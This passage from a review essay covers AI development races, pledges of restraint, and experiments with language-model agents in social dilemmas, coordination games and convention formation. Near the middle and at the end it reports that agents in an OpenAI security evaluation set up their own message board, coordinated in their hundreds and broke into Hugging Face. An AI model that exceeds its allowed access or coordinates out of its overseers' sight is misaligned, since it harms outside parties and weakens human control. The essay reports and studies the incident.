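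The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead no longer reduced the odds of unsafe play. These analyses were exploratory, and players' earlier choices helped determine who was ahead. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without competition.

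It also can't show how people would respond to several rivals whose last moves differ, which is where tit-for-tat runs into trouble.

### Language models with up to four rivals

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), a language-model study, used the same race with two to five players. The players chose simultaneously, and a separate program kept score. In larger groups, each round's earnings followed the formulas of Han and colleagues with b fixed at 4, and the final prize stayed at 100.

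The researchers first tested whether a model could follow the game. Across 685 answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and looked up the payoff for a round without error. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, updated that state 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs 17% of the time. A model can therefore recall the rules and make a valid move without correctly working out the state of the race.

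Small changes in presentation also affected play. In one test, a card listing the immediate consequences of each move raised the share of unsafe choices from 52% to 61%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Another test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Whether the surrounding story changed the model's behaviour then depended on which letter stood for which action. The model had failed the comprehension test for that version, so its choices there are poor evidence of strategy.

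In two-player races, seven other models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe work over the first five rounds. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People averaged 56%, but they varied much more from person to person than any one model did from race to race. Human players showed all eleven patterns of moves that the researchers found, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them.

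Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups, and each raced only against copies of itself. They played 180 races, ten for each combination of model, group size and maximum risk.

| Players | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the group grew. The study had no two-player races with the same setup for comparison. In separate two-player runs, GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe work about 55% of the time. Adding a third player may have changed that rate substantially, but differences between the experiments may also explain the gap.

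Pham and colleagues warn that adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. By the earlier arithmetic, players who all chose safety earned 0.33 per round in groups of three and −0.2 in groups of five. A future experiment could separate the two effects by letting the market grow with the group. It would also need to test whether the models that play understand the game, since the main comprehension test covered only Qwen.

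The instructions mattered far more than group size. Telling GPT-5.4-nano that it represented a very cautious executive reduced its rate of unsafe choices in these larger races to about 3%, and telling it that it represented a bold one raised the rate to about 99%. If deployed agents respond the same way, whoever writes their instructions may affect the race more than the number of competitors does.

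Position in the race had no consistent effect. When given no description of an executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When given a description of a bold executive, it did so 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The second pattern may arise simply because unsafe moves are faster, so players who make many of them tend to lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

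Having more developers can also be dangerous without any rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers well-meaning actors who can each take a step that affects everyone. For example, several laboratories may each have to decide whether to publish the same risky discovery. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic laboratory determines whether the discovery is published.

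Suppose a release would be harmful, and each laboratory independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that somebody releases it is

1 − 0.95ᴺ,

which is 5% for one laboratory, 23% for five and 64% for twenty. In the volunteer's dilemma, extra players make it more likely that nobody acts. Here each laboratory wants to act whenever it thinks that acting is right, so extra players make it more likely that somebody does.

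Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The actors can share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. Each actor can also consider that its own decision matters only when all the others have decided against acting, which suggests that it may be too optimistic. Or the actors can defer to a group decision or an authority.

The second remedy requires no communication. If the laboratories' errors follow a bell curve, five laboratories can keep the total risk at 5% if each requires an estimated benefit about 0.67 standard deviations above zero. With twenty laboratories, the required margin is about 1.15 standard deviations. But a single laboratory that ignores the rule raises the risk to about 9% in either group.

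A majority vote reduces the risk much further. With five laboratories, the chance that three or more make the same mistake is about 0.1%. Requiring unanimous approval would be safer still, but it would let the most pessimistic laboratory block a beneficial release for everyone. If each laboratory recognises a beneficial release 95% of the time, five laboratories all approve it only 77% of the time, and twenty only 36%.

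Deference has other drawbacks. A majority can be wrong, and a rule against acting alone would also restrain a lone laboratory that wanted to warn the public of a danger. The calculation also assumes that laboratories err independently. If all twenty relied on the same flawed safety test, the chance of a harmful release would be 5%, but a vote would not reduce it.

The remedies also assume that the actors want the same thing. A developer that profits from being first may release a system even if it suspects that its rivals' doubts are justified. Sharing evidence won't change that decision unless the group can also change what the developer gains from being first.

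### Promises of restraint in 2026

Real developers have struggled to commit to restraint while others race. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A promise to pause only when well ahead depends on the size of the developer's lead, as does the leader's safety in the race where every team knows all the capabilities. The average lead shrinks as more teams enter, so the promise would apply less often in a crowded field, even if the developer kept it.

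OpenAI held back some of its work in 2026. In July, agents in one of its security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). In September, after internal tests, it shelved the October release of a new model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). These decisions show that a developer can slow down without an agreement. They are also consistent with the race models, because a developer that expects a serious setback of its own has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do.

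On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and pledged to match that commitment. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", which by itself does not bind xAI to anything. ANI (2026) reported both responses in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

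Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had already delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). His position relies on each company's own judgement, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises. Amodei's second step would address this, but it needs rivals to agree. A few firms that slowed down together could still lose ground to those outside the agreement, just as outsiders can benefit from a treaty without joining it.

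On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press (2026) described the accord as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

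Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google signed the accord. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI had welcomed Amodei's essay. Neither DeepSeek nor any other Chinese developer signed. None of the accord's main provisions sets a common pace of development, as Amodei's second step was meant to do.

As of early October 2026, checks on compliance depended mainly on the auditors and on the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit. These checks can show which company has broken a promise, but the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that fails an audit may face no penalty.

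The auditors' reports could also affect the race. An auditor who examines a company's precautions may learn how capable its newest system is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, rivals who learn this may cut their own safety work, so auditors would do better to publish their findings about precautions and keep those about capabilities confidential.

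## Experiments with groups of language-model agents in social dilemmas

In the race experiments with language models, groups had at most five players, and the payoffs changed as the groups grew. Willis and colleagues tested groups of up to 256 agents in three social dilemmas, games in which players who each pursue their own interest leave the group worse off. They were thinking of AI assistants that don't know one another but share a resource, such as an online service that slows down for everyone when too many assistants use it heavily. Similarly, programs gathering training data for language models have already knocked some small code-hosting sites offline.

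### Hundreds of agents with strategies written in advance

Asking a language model for a decision in every round is expensive in a large group, so Willis and colleagues had each model write its strategies beforehand. The model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a short program. Half of the instructions asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "self-interested" or "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game, for a total of 9,216.

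Every game lasts 20 rounds. After each round, agents learn how many of the others cooperated but not which ones, and they can't communicate. In the public goods game, each contributed unit becomes two, which all the agents share equally. In the collective-risk game, contributing costs 1, and everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes. In the common-resource game, agents harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows. If they all harvest heavily in the first round, nothing is left for later rounds.

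The researchers scored each group's total earnings from 0% (the lowest total possible in that game) to 100% (the highest). They formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from a single model's strategies and varied the proportion of collective strategies, drawing 200 random groups for each mix.

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Earnings collapse once the collective share drops to about 40% | Earnings stay good even if all strategies are selfish | Earnings collapse at about 40%, and nearly reach the minimum in mostly selfish groups |
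| Collective risk | High earnings need about 40% collective strategies | About 50% | About 45% |
| Common resource | High earnings at every size if all strategies are collective | Good earnings with any mix at size 4, but only 50% at size 64 even if all are collective | High earnings at every size if all strategies are collective |

Group size mattered most when selfish strategies were the majority. Larger groups with a selfish majority did worse with all three models in the collective-risk game, and with Claude and GPT in the common-resource game. Willis and colleagues describe no comparable effect in the public goods game.

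To see why the models differed, Willis and colleagues ran every program against all possible histories of a seven-round game with four players. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's. Gemini's were closest to a rule that cooperates only if all three other players cooperated in the previous round, while Claude's and GPT's were closest to a rule that needs only one of them to have cooperated. But Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely than the other models' to cooperate in the first round, which the researchers think is why even its selfish groups did well.

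### What happens when users copy success

In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each choose a model and either a selfish or a collective instruction. In every generation, the users' agents play in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compares earnings with one other user and is more likely to copy that user's choices if the other user earned more. Users occasionally change model or instruction at random. The table gives averages from the end of 100 simulations, each lasting 2,000 generations.

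| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Earnings score, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Earnings score, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish instructions dominate all three games. The score of 23% in the collective-risk game is also poor, since a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%. The lowest possible score in that game goes to a group that falls one contributor short of the threshold, because its contributions are wasted.

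Groups of four do better than large groups partly because of group selection. Within any one group, an agent that free-rides earns more than an agent that contributes. But users also compare themselves with users from other groups, and a group of cooperators earns more than a group of free-riders. This comparison helps collective strategies only if some groups contain many more of them than others. When half of all users choose the collective instruction, 31% of random groups of four are at least three-quarters collective, compared with about one in 26,000 groups of 64. Nearly all large groups have close to the same mix as the population, so collective agents in them rarely play mainly with each other.

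The incentives also change with group size. A contributor to the public good gets back 0.5 in a group of four and 0.03 in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, if each of the others contributes half the time, one agent's contribution decides the outcome 37.5% of the time in a group of four and 10% in a group of 64. The experiment can't separate these effects from group selection. It also doesn't test public goods whose return to each contributor stays the same as the group grows. Larger groups of people sometimes cooperated more when the return was held constant in this way.

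In groups of four, the high earnings score in the common resource game was due more to Gemini than to the collective instruction. When the researchers made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the share of collective users fell from 56% to 12%, but the earnings score rose from 91% to 94%. After this change, 87% of users had Gemini with a selfish instruction. In the public goods game, the same change lowered both the share of collective users, from 40% to 18%, and the earnings score, from 65% to 49%. Groups of 64 never scored above 26% in any game, however sensitive users were.

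### The same contribution at every level of risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a different collective-risk game, in which models make a new decision in every round. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions total less than 120, there is a probability p that they all lose whatever they have left. When p is 10%, players keep an average of 36 units each if nobody contributes. If they split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above 50%.

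The researchers had six copies of each model play at eleven levels of risk, from 0% to 100%.

| Model | Average contribution when there is no risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels | Share of the best possible payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
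| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Every model except Grok contributed about 20 at every positive level of risk. Grok's groups reached the target every time but kept contributing long afterward. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain why a model contributes its share at low risk, but it can't explain contributions when there is no risk.

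When asked separately which choice paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet each kept contributing the same amount. An instruction that only the player's own payoff mattered reduced Claude's contribution at zero risk to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4. With this instruction, only GPT responded strongly to the level of risk, contributing 7.7 at 10% risk and 20.1 at 90%.

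Mixing models revealed a weakness that did not appear in groups of one model. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target exactly. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin. Groups of Claude agents could absorb the shortfall because they contribute slightly more than their share.

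Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation. In a population of six, all the agents play in the same group, where whoever contributes least earns most, so imitation favoured Qwen. When the risk was 90%, the models that imitation selected reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, with agents still playing in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The switch from Qwen to Gemini happened in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

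A larger population therefore helped in this study, while larger groups did harm in the study by Willis and colleagues. The two results are consistent because imitation can reward cooperation when groups are small enough to differ and agents can compare their earnings with those of agents in other groups. Huynh and colleagues cite a related 2026 experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues, in which prompts evolved towards defection when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when groups competed.

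### People and models guessing a number together

Large groups can also struggle when all the players want the same thing. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) studied a game in which each player submits a number every round, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's numbers. In half of the games they learn how far the total was from the target, and in the other half they learn only whether it was too high or too low.

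The human results came from a 2011 experiment with 18 groups of 2 to 17 people. The researchers gave language models the same targets and group sizes. The table shows the average number of rounds in games where players learned the exact error and the models reasoned step by step. A game that the group failed to solve counts as 15 rounds.

| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
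|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

People and models both did worse in larger groups. The two DeepSeek models stayed close to the human results. In the smallest groups, all four models beat people when players learned only the direction of the error. People gained much more than the models did from learning the error's exact size.

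Model groups also corrected errors differently from human groups. If the total is 20 too low, the group should add 20 between them. On average, human groups would add about 15 and model groups about 28, so the models tended to overshoot and then swing back. Overshooting is a particular danger in large groups, because ten players who each try to correct the whole error will add 200.

Some people chose a number and kept it for the whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. In games with exact feedback, 4% of people did this in the smallest groups, 12% in the middle ones and 19% in the largest. No model did this in any condition, and most model agents kept changing their numbers even when the total was close to the target.

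People also improved with practice, needing about 0.6 fewer rounds with each successive game when they had exact feedback. The models mostly did not improve. Telling them to settle into consistent roles had no reliable effect in small groups, and mixing different models in a group didn't help. Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to keep its number more often. Groups did best when the model sometimes kept its number and sometimes changed it. A model that always keeps its number cannot correct an error, so a group needs some players who change their numbers and some who keep them.

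Only four of the 18 groups had ten or more players, so the results for large groups are uncertain. The main models also date from 2024 and 2025. Maini and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Riedl that likewise found that language models swung back and forth around the target more as groups grew.

### Remedies in small groups

Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of agents will need institutions that support cooperation, such as reputation systems or ways to communicate. Most tests of such institutions have used small groups.

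*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four remedies for defection, using six language models and four games. Without any remedy, the models defected throughout. Mediators and side-payment contracts worked best. Players can let the mediator act for them, and they know in advance what it will do depending on how many players accept. The mediator at the crossing gave private advice instead.

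Repetition worked much less well when players kept meeting new partners. To address this, the reputation system showed players their new partners' past behaviour. Simulated selection for higher payoffs increased cooperation when the remedies were in place, but selection without remedies reduced it in the large groups that Willis and colleagues studied.

CoopEval has three two-player games and a three-player public goods game with the same payoffs as the shared-tool game, in which each contributed unit returns 0.5 to everyone. A mediator can solve the public goods game by contributing for all three players if they all accept and for nobody if any player refuses. In a larger group, this rule would have the same problem as tit-for-tat thresholds, because a strict requirement is fragile and a tolerant one invites free-riding. Tewolde and colleagues didn't test how often agents would accept in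 a larger group.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether models respond to a stranger's reputation, but only in pairs. Reputation is harder to use in a public goods game, where withholding a contribution to punish one player also hurts innocent players.

Other researchers have tested remedies in simulations of a shared resource, often fish in a lake. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, which several later studies build on. Even the best model of the time kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did made the resource last four months longer.

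Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. Four candidates proposed harvesting plans and the other agents voted. The winning plan guided the agents, but each still decided privately how much to take. Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare score by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. Leaders also saw what every agent had harvested and reported on it, so better monitoring may account for part of the gain.

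Agents can also make binding laws. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a fishery, built on GovSim, in which five agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs lasted to the end without anyone starving if agents could make laws, compared with 52.5% if they could not. This evidence is weak because the difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.211).

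When the lake could no longer feed five agents, lawmaking raised the share of successful runs only from 0% to 2.5%. The agents often proposed removing a member but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named who would be removed. A shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate to 27.5%, mostly by letting all five survive. Extended reasoning produced the same rate, but every success involved removing members. Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone raised the rate to only 15%.

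Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, let agents give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. In test runs with ten simple programs instead of language models, cooperation collapsed soon after the researchers switched punishment off. In the runs with language models, the researchers switched off voting on a shared rule, learning from successful peers, or both, but always left punishment on. These tests therefore don't show how much punishment helped the language models cooperate.

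Groups with neither voting nor learning from peers survived for 16 of a possible 50 rounds. Groups with only learning survived for 18 rounds, and groups with only voting survived for 27. The published averages imply about 23 rounds for groups with both, so learning from successful peers may have made voting less effective. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents with selfish starting instructions copied peers who had gained in the short term by overfishing.

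| Remedy | Study | Players | Variation in group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, reputation, mediators, contracts | Tewolde and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Only between different games |
| Reputation | Jung and colleagues | 2 | None |
| Elected leaders | Faulkner and colleagues | 8 and 20 | Two sizes |
| Laws passed by vote | Rehm | 5 | None |
| Punishment | Gupta and colleagues | 10 simple programs | None |

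Faulkner and colleagues emphasise average gains, which do not show whether elections work better in groups of 8 or of 20. None of these studies tested a remedy in groups of 64, the size at which cooperation collapsed in Willis and colleagues' experiments. Gupta and colleagues designed their voting method for large populations, since each agent needs only two requests, one to propose a rule and one to vote.

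### What toy games can show about real agents

Small changes in wording can alter the results of these experiments. In Rehm's study, adding a single sentence could raise the rate at which agents approved their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Agents also passed the same removal law 8% of the time when the preview named a victim and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. Jung and colleagues found that a brief reminder to maximise the total payoff over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to return cooperation. In the common-resource game studied by Willis and colleagues, all three models responded to the word "collective" with strategies closer to the selfish set than to the other collective strategies.

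The agents in Willis and colleagues' study also used fixed programs. A program can respond to what others do, but it can't change its own rule when that rule is failing. However, a developer can read and test the program before deployment. Models that decide afresh every round are not necessarily more flexible. In the collective-risk study, their contributions were nearly constant.

The agents were also anonymous by design, which suits assistants that share an online service but not agents with permanent names. The collapse in groups of 64 therefore shows what may happen when agents cannot identify or punish defectors.

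Most of these experiments also used small, cheap models. Huynh and colleagues chose theirs because companies might deploy such models in large numbers. More capable models may behave differently, but not always better. In CoopEval's games without remedies, both large and small models defected, with or without extended reasoning.

Results from one model may not carry over to another. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents passed advice to their successors over ten generations. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those based on GPT-4o. The design couldn't show whether selection caused these changes or whether each model tended to drift in one direction when it wrote new strategies. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every new strategy from a fixed collection.

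*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* objects more broadly that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. It proposes that researchers instead identify properties that affect how agents interact, measure whether agents have them, and work out their consequences. Some of these properties would be visible in a single agent, and others only when agents interact.

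This objection applies most strongly to the exact figures, such as the 40% of collective strategies that Claude's groups needed. It applies less to effects of the games themselves. Whatever model the agents use, a contributor to a fixed public good gets back less in a larger group, and large random groups resemble one another. An advanced agent would face the same incentives but might respond to them better.

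Some of the experiments already measure the kind of properties the paper proposes. Maini and colleagues measured how often agents change their minds, and Huynh and colleagues measured whether agents keep paying after their payments no longer matter. But a property measured at one group size may not hold at another. People in the largest groups were almost five times as likely as those in the smallest to keep the same number throughout a game, so a test on pairs would have missed most of this behaviour.

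## How behaviour and conventions spread in large populations

A practice can spread through a population because each player keeps adjusting to what the others do. The outcome depends on how the players learn, and the best-known guarantee about learning applies to two players with directly opposed interests.

A two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, has a value v, the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee whatever the second does. The second player can also keep the first from averaging more than v. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0. Many simple learning rules would let both players earn, in the long run, almost as much as their best single action would have earned. For example, a rule can raise the probability of actions that would have earned high payoffs so far.

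Whatever mix of actions the second player has used, some single action would have earned the first player at least v on average. The first player's learning rule therefore earns at least v on average, minus an amount that shrinks over time. By the same argument, the second player loses at most v on average, plus a shrinking amount. The first player's average gain and the second player's average loss must therefore both approach v, even if their choices keep cycling from round to round.

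### Why learning may never settle

This argument works because the two players' payoffs sum to zero. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a two-player game in which the players' interests only partly conflict. When each player responds to the other's average past behaviour, they go through longer and longer cycles, so even their averages never settle.

With three players, the guarantee fails even if the payoffs sum to zero. Shapley's game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and loses whatever the other two gain in total, but the first two players still learn exactly as they did before.

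A third player also makes averages less informative. Suppose Ann and Bob alternate between both choosing A and both choosing B. They always match, but each chooses A half of the time, just as if they had each flipped a coin and matched in only half of the rounds. Carol's best choice may depend on how often they match, which she can't work out from their separate averages.

Part of the guarantee still holds with more than two players. If a larger game consists of separate two-player contests and all the payoffs add up to zero, only the players' average strategies matter, and they approach an equilibrium. In any game, each of these learners still does about as well as its best single action would have done against what the others played.

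Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (journal version 2018), studied learning in typical games instead of specially designed ones. They drew the payoffs at random and held them fixed while the players learned. Each player scored every action by what it would have earned in past rounds, giving older rounds less weight, and chose high-scoring actions more often.

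When players forget quickly or respond weakly to the scores, their behaviour settles at a single point. When they remember for longer or respond more strongly, players with similar interests settle at one of several points, but the behaviour of players with opposed interests often becomes chaotic. It never settles, and tiny differences at the start grow until long-term prediction is impossible. In one group of examples with three players and 20 actions each, the probability of a given action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

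With more players, learning fails to settle at a single point under a wider range of conditions. In two-player zero-sum games, Sanders and colleagues found chaos only in the limit where players forget almost nothing. With three or more players, they found it over a range of forgetting rates. As the number of players grows without limit, the range of conditions that guarantees a single resting point shrinks to nothing.

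The mathematical result assumes a very large number of actions, but the simulations could cover only small games, because even ten players with ten actions each require 100 billion random payoffs. Random payoffs also lack the structure of many real games. For example, in the shared-tool game with an individual return of 0.75, keeping the unit always yields 0.25 more than contributing it, so these learners would settle on mostly keeping it in a group of any size.

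A simple game can become unstable as more players join. Suppose AI assistants choose between two servers, each of which slows down as more assistants use it. After each round, every assistant cuts its odds of choosing the busier server by about 10% for each extra assistant there. Fewer than 40 assistants end up evenly divided, but with more than 40, they overcorrect and any small imbalance grows. With 100, about 99% of them end up using one server in one round and the other in the next.

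Later work has studied chaos in large populations directly. *The emergence of chaos in population game dynamics induced by comparisons* (2024) traces it to players who compare strategies, and *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) examines it among risk-sensitive learners. Bielawski and colleagues found that memory loss can prevent chaos, which is consistent with the finding that forgetting helped in the random games.

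### The naming game

Behaviour settles more easily when everybody gains by agreeing. A convention is a shared way of acting that each player follows because the others do, such as driving on the left. Researchers use the naming game to study how conventions arise. Randomly paired players each pick a word and earn a reward if the words match, but they earn nothing for agreement across the whole population.

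Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (journal version 2025), had language models play this game in populations of 24 copies of the same model. The agents chose from ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its own last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a larger population.

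Every population settled on one letter. With three of the four models, this happened within about 15 rounds. Each round has as many pairings as there are agents, so an agent takes part in about 30 pairings in that time. Populations of 200 took a similar number of rounds, so they reached agreement even though most pairs of agents had never met.

The letters were equally good, but populations settled on some far more often than others. When the choice included the letter A, the population always settled on it because individual agents strongly preferred it. But a population could also favour one letter when its members had no initial preference.

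In one example, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memories, given only Q and M, chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By an agent's third interaction, the figure was 56.3%. The difference came from how agents reacted to failure. After two failures, agents that had tried M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while agents that had tried Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore agreed on M more often than on Q in later pairings, and each success made an agent more likely to repeat its choice.

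Ashery and colleagues then tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and added a committed minority of agents that always used the other letter. If the minority was large enough, the whole population switched.

The share of committed agents needed to change a population's convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population already used. In a population of 48, 2% is one agent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. Experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%, but these results show that this figure is not a safe assumption for a population of AI agents.

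The thresholds also depend on the experiment's design. Agents remembered only their last five interactions, or three for Llama 3, so they quickly forgot how long a convention had lasted. For most models, the minority had to succeed within 30 rounds, and a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### When group size changes the outcome

The follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the population size. The simulations ranged from two agents to a million, according to Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, where some of the researchers work.

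The researchers measured how likely each model was to choose each of two words for each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these stored probabilities, because calling a language model for every move would have been too slow. In smaller populations, the results closely matched those from live models.

The study used four models and eleven word pairs, many of them socially sensitive. In populations of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. Individual agents had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his" in all four models, but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

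| Model | Word pair | What happened as the population grew |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | short, tall | The outcome was already certain with two agents |
| Llama 3.1 | straight, gay | Individual agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay" |
| GPT-4o | White, African | Agents had no initial preference, but the share of groups choosing "African" rose from 63% to 100% |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | Black, White | The outcome became certain only at about 10,000 agents |
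| Llama 3.1 | old, young | Large groups increasingly failed to agree |

Outcomes become more predictable in large populations because luck averages out. In a small group, a few early matches can establish either of two competing words as the convention. Similarly, if each person in a poll independently has a 55% chance of choosing one option, that option wins a majority 63% of the time in a group of 11, 84% in a group of 101 and 99.9% in a group of 1,001.

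In the naming game, agents also respond to earlier choices, which can turn a slight lead into complete agreement. For some word pairs, agreement is stable on only one of the words, so a large population always moves towards it. For other pairs, agreement on either word is stable, and the starting mix of choices determines which one the population settles on. Large populations all start with nearly the same mix, so they keep settling on the same word.

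In the study's title, "misalignment" means a gap between the choices of individual agents and the choice of the group, not a conflict with human values. Every population consisted of copies of one model that met at random. Mixed populations, or agents that talk mainly to a few neighbours, may behave differently.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined agents that respond to the balance of opinion in the whole group. A standard formula for this gives the chance that an agent chooses opinion A as

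½ × (1 + tanh(βm + h)),

where m is the share of the group that holds A minus the share that holds B, β is the pull of the majority and h is the agent's own preference. With β at 2 and h at −0.3, an agent facing an evenly divided group chooses A only 35% of the time. But if nearly everyone starts with A, about 95% of the group continues to hold it.

The study measured β and the strength of the agents' own preference in three models, with groups of 20 to 500 agents. As groups grew, β stayed about the same or rose slightly, while the agents' own preference tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely to hold an opinion that their members would not choose alone.

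However, seeing the whole group does not always help agents agree. The follow-up study cites earlier work in which agents with this information failed to agree once the group passed a certain size.

### The message board of July 2026

In these experiments, the researchers decided who could communicate, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI created their own means of communication. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone on its own task. One agent left a request for help where others could read it, and 53 agents posted more than a thousand messages within three hours.

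The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

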